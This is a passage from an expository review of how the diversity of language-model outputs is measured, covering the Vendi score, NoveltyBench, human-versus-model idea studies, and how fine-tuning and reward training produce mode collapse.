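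*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. For the three outputs, the version that ignores how common each idea is gives 2, and the version that considers only the most common idea gives 1.5. The original score lies between the two.

The Vendi score can be read as the number of different items only if unrelated ideas have a similarity close to 0, and with real embeddings they don't. If ten answers to one prompt express ten different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, as Schaeffer and colleagues' medians suggest, the Vendi score is only about 3.2. The score can still rank sets that share a prompt and an embedding model, but a score of 3.2 does not mean the set contains three ideas.

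### NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NOVELTYBENCH* around the number of distinct outputs. They reviewed 67 recent papers that introduced benchmarks and found that over 90 per cent judged a model on a single answer or its best one. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* also criticises tests that score each answer in isolation, because they cannot penalise mode collapse.

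NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that ought to get different answers from different people. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, in four groups:

- random choices, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die
- factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa
- creative writing, such as telling a riddle
- matters of opinion, such as the best car to buy in 2023

Eight of the researchers answered each of these prompts to provide a human comparison. The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. The team removed inappropriate requests, limited the influence of a few very active users, and had GPT-4o select prompts that allow several valid answers. On 100 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them 85 per cent of the time.

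The benchmark counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model, DeBERTa, to make the same judgement. To score a model, they ask it the same question ten times at temperature 1. DeBERTa compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the distinct score.

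A second score, called utility, adds quality. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier idea is worth nothing to this user. With k answers,

utility = (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8^k) × sum over new ideas of 0.8^(position − 1) × quality

A reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, scores the quality of each answer, and the researchers convert its scores to a scale from 1 to 10. With ten answers, the first has a weight of 0.22 and the last a weight of 0.03. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 9, has a utility of about 2.0, while a model that gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 5, has a utility of 5.0.

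Utility suits someone who wants to see several options, but not someone who keeps only the best one. A person who keeps one answer gets a 9 from the repetitive model and a 5 from the varied one, but the benchmark ranks the two models in the opposite order.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models. The scores for two model families whose sizes are published show the main pattern. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

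| Model | Parameters (billions) | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models in a family tend to give fewer distinct answers, but the largest Llama model was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65). The Llama models also come from three releases, so they differ in more than size.

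The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models, but it had one of the lower utility scores because many of its answers were poor. The smallest Gemma 2 model had the highest utility. When Zhang and colleagues set the user's patience to zero, so that only the first answer counted, the larger models did better. As patience rose, the larger models' scores fell faster than the smaller models' scores.

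The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models on a different task, asking 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had a mean similarity of 0.805. Earlier researchers, using their own prompts, reported that older models typically exceeded 0.8, so newer models do not appear to be much more varied on this measure.

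### Style, length and the choice of embedding

An embedding reflects a text's style as well as its content. The students in Terwiesch and colleagues' data wrote in the first person, asked rhetorical questions and used slang, while GPT-4 described every product in similar third-person prose. The students' mixed styles might make their embeddings differ more, so their ideas would look more varied than they are.

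The researchers checked for this by standardising the style of all 400 ideas. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite each one as a neutral product description, within five words of the original length and without adding or dropping features. They then embedded the rewritten ideas and compared the gap between students and GPT-4 before and after rewriting. To check that the meaning had survived, they measured the similarity of each idea to its rewritten version. They also repeated the comparison with a statistical adjustment for word count. However, the rewriting model could also remove some real differences between ideas.

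Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments show that style can greatly affect an embedding measure. When they told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose by 66 per cent within models. The effective number of ideas, which they counted from labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the labeller could not classify 39 to 45 per cent of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20 per cent of the original answers.

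Results also depend on the embedding model. Su and colleagues built collections of Wikipedia sentences with known differences in diversity and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. With one embedding model, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both variety and balance. With a second it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was strong on balance but weak on variety. An embedding model designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic, as expected.

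### Set size and nonsense

Most measures change with the number of outputs. The number of distinct outputs never falls as a model produces more answers, and a Vendi score cannot exceed the size of the set. Measures that add up distances, such as the total length of a spanning tree, grow with the set, while the average length of the tree's links tends to shrink as the outputs fill the space. Mean pairwise similarity is an exception, and it is popular partly because its expected value is the same for ten random draws as for a thousand.

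The simplest way to correct for differences in set size is to compare sets of equal size, as Terwiesch and colleagues did when they drew 100 ideas from each model's pool of 2,000. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* suggests another method, borrowed from ecology, for a test in which models free-associate lists of words. The tester can treat each different word as a species and estimate how many more different words the model would eventually produce, instead of dividing the number of different words by the number of requests.

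Garbled outputs can raise a diversity score because they are unlike everything else in the set. Terwiesch and colleagues warn that raising the temperature above 1 can increase diversity scores this way while lowering quality. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality. Coverage is less vulnerable, since garbled outputs are rarely close to a sensible reference idea.

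A tester can also discard bad outputs before measuring the variety of the rest. The essay proposes this for estimation puzzles, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The tester would discard any answer more than a hundred times too high or too low, then measure the variety of methods behind the remaining answers. This works where a rough check exists, but filtering product ideas requires judging their quality, and too strict a filter could remove the unusual ideas that make a set diverse.

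### Agreement with human judgement

Su and colleagues tested whether diversity measures can correctly rank sets whose diversity is already known. Each set contained 10,000 items, and the researchers changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how many broader fields the topics came from. They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation fell by about half on real sentences. On real sentences, the Vendi score reached 0.77 and average nearest-neighbour distance 0.82. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, scored highest at 0.88.

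Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. But their sets were far larger than the pools people choose from and were made of single sentences, so their ranking of measures may not hold for fifty product ideas. They also relied on Wikipedia's topic labels instead of asking people which sets seemed more varied.

Studies that compare automatic measures with human judgements report mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested BLEU, ROUGE (a related word-overlap score) and BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, on hand-labelled pairs of answers. All three diverged from the human labels, so the team trained its own classifier. It agreed with the human labels on 79 per cent of 100 unseen pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71 per cent according to its appendix. Either figure leaves room for error, since the benchmark makes several such decisions for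 each prompt. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over 1,100 prompts, but a consistent tendency to split or merge groups would bias the results.

In an earlier experiment, which Schaeffer and colleagues summarise, Tevet and Berant compared automatic measures with human ratings of how much the content of a set varied. The best automatic measure was cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, but it did worse than human raters. Every embedding-based measure did worse still on sets with a constant amount of variation in wording, so some of these measures' apparent ability to detect differences in meaning had come from differences in wording.

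Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar weakness in individual pairs. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs that expressed different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, a threshold that earlier work had used as a sign of convergence. They conclude that nobody has validated a measure of similarity in meaning for the kinds of prompt and number of answers that researchers now study. Language models could judge instead, but they favour text that resembles their own, and their ratings shift with the wording of the request. Human ratings are expensive, and Su and colleagues note that the quality of the texts can influence people's judgements of how varied they are, which would make set diversity hard to separate from quality.

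## How much less varied are language models' ideas than people's?

A similarity score for a model's answers means little unless the same embedding model has also scored people's answers to the same task. The most detailed comparison of this kind uses product ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues collected from students and GPT-4.

### Fifty students and one model

The student ideas come from a product design course in an MBA programme at a US university. In 2021, fifty students, each working alone, thought up physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, a cap that kept the projects small enough for one semester. The researchers later drew 200 ideas at random from the several hundred the students produced. One idea from such a class was a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds away for walking.

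In May 2023 the researchers gave GPT-4 the students' prompt and collected 100 ideas. They collected another 100 after adding six successful ideas from earlier years of the course to the prompt. The temperature was 0.7, the default at the time. GPT-4's ideas averaged about 70 words and the students' 63.

The mean pairwise similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas, 0.41 among GPT-4's ideas from the plain prompt and 0.43 among its ideas from the prompt with examples. If distance is one minus similarity, GPT-4's ideas were on average 75 per cent as far apart as the students' with the plain prompt, and 73 per cent with the examples. These similarities can't be compared with the 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between different ideas for the same prompt, because the two teams used embedding models with different scales. Only the gap between people and models within one study is informative.

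Some of the gap comes from writing style, but most comes from the products themselves. When a language model rewrote all 400 ideas in a uniform style, 80 per cent of the gap remained for the plain prompt and 90 per cent for the prompt with examples.

The study compares fifty people with one model, so it can't show whether GPT-4's ideas are less varied than a single student's would be. A company choosing between a staff brainstorm and a chatbot does face that comparison, however. Diversity fell sharply when Terwiesch and colleagues started a new GPT-4o session for each idea, even though this might seem closer to asking separate people. Students bring different experiences to the same prompt, while each new session starts from the same probabilities and has no record of earlier ideas.

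### Other tasks and other models

Terwiesch and colleagues then ran the same analysis on data from three other research teams, which gave them five datasets in all. Boussioux and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 for unmet needs in a circular economy, where firms reuse and recycle materials, and then for businesses that would meet such needs. They prompted GPT-4 in six ways for each task. Hubert and colleagues gave 151 American adults and GPT-4 a consequences task, which asks what would follow from an imagined event. Stevenson and colleagues asked 42 Dutch students and GPT-3 for unusual uses of everyday objects.

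The last column of the table gives the model's average distance between ideas as a percentage of people's.

| Task | Model | Similarity, people | Similarity, model | Model's distance relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 | 73 to 75% |
| Circular economy, needs | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 48 to 74% |
| Circular economy, businesses | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 52 to 71% |
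| Consequences | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 82% |
| Unusual uses | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 98% |

The models' ideas were more alike than people's in every row of the table. Two other measures, similarity to the average of the remaining ideas and the length of the minimum spanning tree, gave the same direction in all 32 comparisons. Those comparisons aren't all independent, because six GPT-4 conditions share each of Boussioux's human baselines. The gap is largest for the business tasks and nearly zero for the unusual-uses task, but that task was also tested with the oldest model, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

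The variety of ideas depends on the model. Terwiesch and colleagues gave the student-product prompt to eight more models, generated 2,000 ideas with each and compared random samples of 100. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 reached 97 or 98 per cent of the students' diversity, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 88 per cent, and o3-mini reached only 64 per cent. No model quite matched the students. Release date was a poor guide to diversity, since o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 both came out in January 2025.

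On this one prompt, the most varied models' ideas were nearly as varied as those of fifty MBA students. This may not hold elsewhere, since newer models fall much further short of people's variety on other tasks.

### When people write with a model's help

Many people use a model for a starting idea and do the rest themselves, which might preserve more of their variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, tested this with 293 British residents. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that the writers could read but not copy and paste. Almost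 nine in ten of those offered ideas asked for at least one.

Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help. Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4 per cent higher on novelty than unaided stories and 3.7 per cent higher on usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1 and 9.0 per cent.

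Access to GPT-4's ideas also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story from 0 to 100 on how similar its embedding was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. The aided stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's suggestions, which is consistent with the suggestions having anchored the writers.

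In the same experiment, GPT-4's ideas also narrowed the gap in quality between writers. Before writing, each participant had taken a short creativity test, which asked for ten words as different in meaning as possible. Writers who did poorly on it gained the most from GPT-4's ideas, up to 10.7 per cent in novelty and 11.5 per cent in usefulness, and caught up with the others. Those who did well gained almost nothing, and Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the ideas made the best stories better than what the most creative writers could write alone. The ideas are therefore much more useful to someone who publishes every story than to an editor who picks one from a large pile, because most of the improvement is in stories that the editor would have rejected.

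Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found greater overlap when they reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people did small creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or with no help. Lee and Chung had reported large gains in rated creativity for the ChatGPT users. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original analysis on the same data and reproduced the main results, with gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

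Lee and Chung had judged each answer separately, whereas Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch compared the answers with one another. One task was to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. The Mack Institute, a Wharton research centre that Terwiesch co-directs, reports in its summary *New in Nature* that 94 per cent of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who didn't use ChatGPT were all unique. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons.

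The toy is an extreme case. An idea stops being unique as soon as one other person has it, so the percentage of unique ideas can be very low even when the ideas are not all the same. The participants used GPT-3.5, an old model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's news site, they often typed similar prompts, which may explain part of the overlap.

Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that the original tasks came from everyday life and measured individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group, citing a 2025 reply by Lee and Chung. Someone looking for a birthday present loses nothing if a stranger in another city buys the same one. This limits what the overlap implies for business, but the finding still holds because Lee and Chung randomly assigned participants to the conditions.

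A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies of people who created something with a model's help. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations, which publication bias does not explain. If the similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a random AI-assisted piece will be more typical of its group than a random unassisted piece is of its own about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

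The effect also depends on the task. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a longer preprint of the same work, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) found that similarity rose more when a task confined people to a narrow subject than when it left them almost free. The toy experiment fits this pattern. But another of Lee and Chung's experiments showed no clear drop in diversity, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers suggested its task was too constrained to allow one. Perhaps the effect is greatest for moderately constrained tasks, where people have many good answers to choose from and a model keeps returning to a few. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

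### What a shared model costs its users

A small rise in similarity matters little to any one writer, but Doshi and Hauser compare the wider situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. Writers who learn that GPT-4's ideas raise their ratings have a reason to use them, and as more do, published stories become more alike.

The same holds for any idea that loses value when rivals have it too. A slogan can't make a phone stand out if nine other phones use it. Picking the best of many outputs gives little protection against this, because companies that use the same model and similar standards may well pick similar ideas.

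Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, turn this argument into a measurement. They define crowding as the average similarity between two independent outputs for the same task, on a scale from 0 to 1. People crowd one another too, since many of them will think of using a tyre as a swing. What counts against a model is therefore the crowding beyond the human level:

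excess crowding = model crowding − human crowding (or zero, if the difference is negative)

They also report a diversity ratio:

diversity ratio = (1 − model crowding) ÷ (1 − human crowding)

A diversity ratio of 1 means that the model's outputs are as varied as people's. When variety is measured by cosine similarity, the ratio is calculated in the same way as the last column of the table above, so GPT-4's 75 per cent on student products is a ratio of 0.75.

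Excess crowding then enters a simple economic model. Suppose X rivals use the same model, and let γ be the value of having a distinctive output. Azad and Baten treat excess crowding as the rate at which each rival's output makes one's own redundant, which gives

cost of using the model = γ × (1 − exp(−X × excess crowding))

A person gains by using the model only if the private benefit of better or quicker work exceeds this loss. The loss grows with each additional rival and levels off at γ, when the output has no distinctiveness left.

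The worst result in the tests came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on slogans for a new smartphone. Its diversity ratio was 0.18 and its excess crowding 0.331, which imply a crowding of about 0.60 for people's slogans and 0.93 for the model's. The cost is 28 per cent of γ if one rival uses the same model, 48 per cent if two do, and 96 per cent if ten do. A company whose private benefit is worth 40 per cent of γ therefore gains from using GPT-5.4 if one rival also uses it, but not if two do.

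These percentages depend heavily on the formula. Excess crowding is a difference between two average similarities, so a value of 0.331 does not mean that a third of all pairs clash. In this model, even a tiny excess eventually destroys all of an output's distinctiveness if there are enough rivals. That result follows from the exponential form, not from any data. Azad and Baten call the form a convenient choice and argue that the conclusion requires only a penalty that rises with crowding and with the number of users. That weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't determine where the break-even point lies.

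The measured ratios are better supported because each has a human baseline. Azad and Baten used 87 short stories posted on Reddit in answer to three prompts, 3,047 unusual uses for five objects from 109 people, and 659 smartphone slogans from 95 people they recruited. They generated 50 outputs per prompt with each of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they measured similarity with embeddings of the full text, the ratio was below 1 for all nine combinations of model and task.

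They then repeated the comparison with measures closer to the underlying ideas. For stories, they compared plot synopses. For unusual uses, they grouped the answers by use and measured crowding as the chance that two answers proposed the same one.

| What the measure compares | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, plot synopsis | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
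| Unusual uses, same use or not | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The models' ratios are all below 1, but the gap shrinks as the measure moves from wording toward content. The change is largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on unusual uses, where the ratio is 0.31 with embeddings and 0.72 when the researchers count shared uses. A good part of the gap in the embeddings must therefore come from each model's uniform way of writing. Style also accounted for some of the gap in the rewriting test on the student products, but only 10 to 20 per cent.

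Azad and Baten's method needs no experiment with human users, so a developer can run it before releasing a model. However, it measures only the model's suggestions, which people then edit, combine and reject. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment ended up less than one point more alike on a 100-point scale. The ratio also depends on the prompt as well as the model, and prompts that assigned a different personality to each request raised it in eight of the nine combinations.

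### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim about sameness in language models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who argue in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models repeat themselves and one another, with long-term risks to human creativity. In their leading example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

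In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-evaluation, based partly on answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They also collected new answers, in which three clustering methods always found more than two clusters. One method found between 22 and 41 for each of twelve topics. The picture that had suggested two clusters was a two-dimensional projection of data with many hundreds of dimensions, and in the new data such a projection kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because each model's answers about it differed less from one another than its answers on the other eleven topics did.

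In Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that 90 per cent of the 2,150 answers used the river and only 3 per cent used weaving, which was not even the second most common metaphor. The remaining answers used well over a hundred other metaphors. The original description was therefore wrong about the second cluster and understated how dominant the first was.

Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores also hold up in part. They reported that 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase diversity. That is two to three times the share that Schaeffer and colleagues found among pairs expressing different ideas. So there is some real repetition, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison with answers to unrelated prompts implied.

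They also measured similarity between models, and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question typically came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be 1 if every model answered in its own way and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so eight is hard to read as strong evidence for either.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Jiang and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three prompts, but they discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of their paid participants' submissions. As more people use chatbots, it gets harder to collect ideas that people came up with on their own.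 That makes the 2021 student ideas hard to replace, and it is a reason for some caution about Azad and Baten's slogans, which they collected online.

The studies with human baselines make it likely that models are also less varied than people on the open-ended prompts in the Hivemind study, but they don't show by how much. The gap was 2 to 36 per cent on student products, depending on the model, and 2 to 69 per cent on unusual uses, depending on the model and on whether the researchers compared embeddings or ideas.

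Jiang and colleagues also concluded that developers must restore diversity through training, because the special decoding method had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one failed decoding method shows nothing about other ways of using a model, especially since human raters had not found its output more diverse than that of ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues also had no experiment in which a change to training helped. These objections concern how to restore diversity, so whether training caused the similarity remains open.

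## Why does training for higher scores narrow what a model produces?

Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether training causes the sameness they measured, but there is a simple reason to expect that it does. Post-training aims to raise an average score and doesn't reward a model for keeping the second-best answer available. The surest way to raise the average over many possible answers is to give nearly all the probability to the one that scores best.

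### What reward training converges to

In reward training, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training shifts probability toward the high scorers. The scores come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly so that the text stays coherent:

objective = average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

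The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible point, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. So reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) must have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

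where ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model can give three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The table uses the entropy, −sum of p × ln p, and the effective number of answers calculated from it.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward | Entropy | Effective number |
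|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00003 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.1 |

With the weaker penalty, the mean reward rises by 9 per cent, almost all the variety disappears, and the quality spread shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01. A user who takes a single answer is better off. But a user who draws ten answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward can also expect about 1.10, because ten draws nearly always include answer 2. A user who prefers answer 3 is much worse off after training. Ten draws from the original model include it 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.03 per cent for the trained model.

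*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) called plain reward maximisation a flawed objective for language models because it makes the distribution collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that the KL penalty does little to prevent this at the strengths people use. At the optimum, the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(reward gap ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other increase by a factor of more than 10^43. The formula does not account for errors in the reward, so a gap that is pure noise has the same effect.

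They also tested the formula in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rare one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the rare answer becomes more likely than the common one when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than the abstract of the 2026 conference version, which says that training tends to concentrate probability under common settings, so it may not do so in others.

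In practice, language models stop well short of the formula's end point. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user requests with two standard reward-training methods. The reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with one method and 15.6 with the other, while the mean distance between answers fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of functionally distinct answers was 4.0 before training and 3.9 or 4.0 after, a difference well within the margin of error.

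### When several answers are equally good

Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 otherwise. The formula then removes wrong answers and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. A correct answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare compared with common correct ones, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula can't explain this collapse, since it predicts that the model will keep its original odds.

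Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the path that training takes instead of its end point. Each update to an answer is proportional to

current probability × (reward − current average reward)

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers score 0.4 above it. Multiplying that difference by each answer's probability gives updates of 0.16 and 0.08. The gap between the two answers grows, so the first answer's next update is even larger relative to the second's. Which answer ends up dominating depends on small early differences, which would explain why some runs settled on 2.

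The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the updates shrink. Sinha and colleagues' equation leaves out the penalty, which pulls the odds back toward their starting values. The result therefore applies best to training with a weak penalty or none, although they say the collapse is unavoidable even with a penalty. In a test on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploring.

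### Typicality bias

So far the reward has been a fair measure of quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it isn't, because the people whose preferences train reward models lean toward familiar text. They call this typicality bias. It has support in psychology, where researchers have found that people like things more after seeing them often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward as

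reward = true quality + α × ln(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns which text is common. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If the three answers in the example are equally good and α is 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and the first answer rises from 50 to 66 per cent. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6, and it rises to 95 per cent. Among equally good answers, the bias favours the one the model already gave most often, much as a very low temperature would. The quality spread stays at zero, and only set diversity falls.

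Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and used two base models to measure how typical each answer was. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. If one answer in a pair was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score were 42 to 47 per cent higher.

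They then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 52 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. GPT-4 made the choices in one of these datasets, and another mixed different kinds of annotation, so the results only partly reflect human preferences.

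The tests show that raters favour typical text, but this preference may be reasonable. Clear, fluent writing is both more probable and more helpful, and pairs matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and fluency. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not train a model on preferences with the bias removed, so how much the bias contributes to mode collapse is unknown.

Preference data can't be the whole cause, because much of the diversity is lost before training uses any. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. Its diversity score was 45.4 per cent as a base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 70 per cent of the drop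 came from supervised fine-tuning, although DPO then roughly halved the remaining score.

### Which stage loses the variety

Early evidence suggested that reward training narrows outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further on human preferences. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The preference-trained model's summaries were much more alike than the fine-tuned model's, both in wording and by sentence embeddings. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs.

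Two of their results complicate this account. On general instructions, an initial test found no meaningful differences in diversity, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts. And when they raised the KL penalty to keep the model closer to its fine-tuned version, its summaries became less varied. The formula predicts the opposite, which again suggests that real training runs do not reach the end point it describes.

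Kirk and colleagues compared the preference-trained model with the fine-tuned one, so they could not see how much diversity had been lost in fine-tuning itself. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how each training stage changes the diversity of the model's next-token predictions and of its finished outputs, and found that fine-tuning and reward training affect them differently.

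*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses better material, the open model family Olmo 3. Its developers trained several lines of models from one base model and released a copy after every stage of training. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other language models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reward training with automatic checks, without imitation or preference training.

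Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. The Tülu row comes from the poem scores above.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward training with automatic checks | Left at the end |
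|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | −54 | −22 | | 24 (after DPO) |

Supervised fine-tuning changes variety more than any other step in every line that includes it. The size of the change depends on the data. The Instruct line started from a model that had already narrowed, and it regained about 40 per cent of the lost variety when it learned from more sources. DPO then removed much of what it had regained, and the two lines finished with nearly the same variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when the loss happens and how sharp it is, but not how much variety remains at the end.

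RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of its variety even though the Olmo developers use no KL penalty in reward training. This is evidence against the idea that maximising reward must quickly destroy variety. But RL-Zero was not trained for most of the 15 tasks, and it was a much weaker model than Think, answering 50 to 61 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly against Think's 93 per cent.

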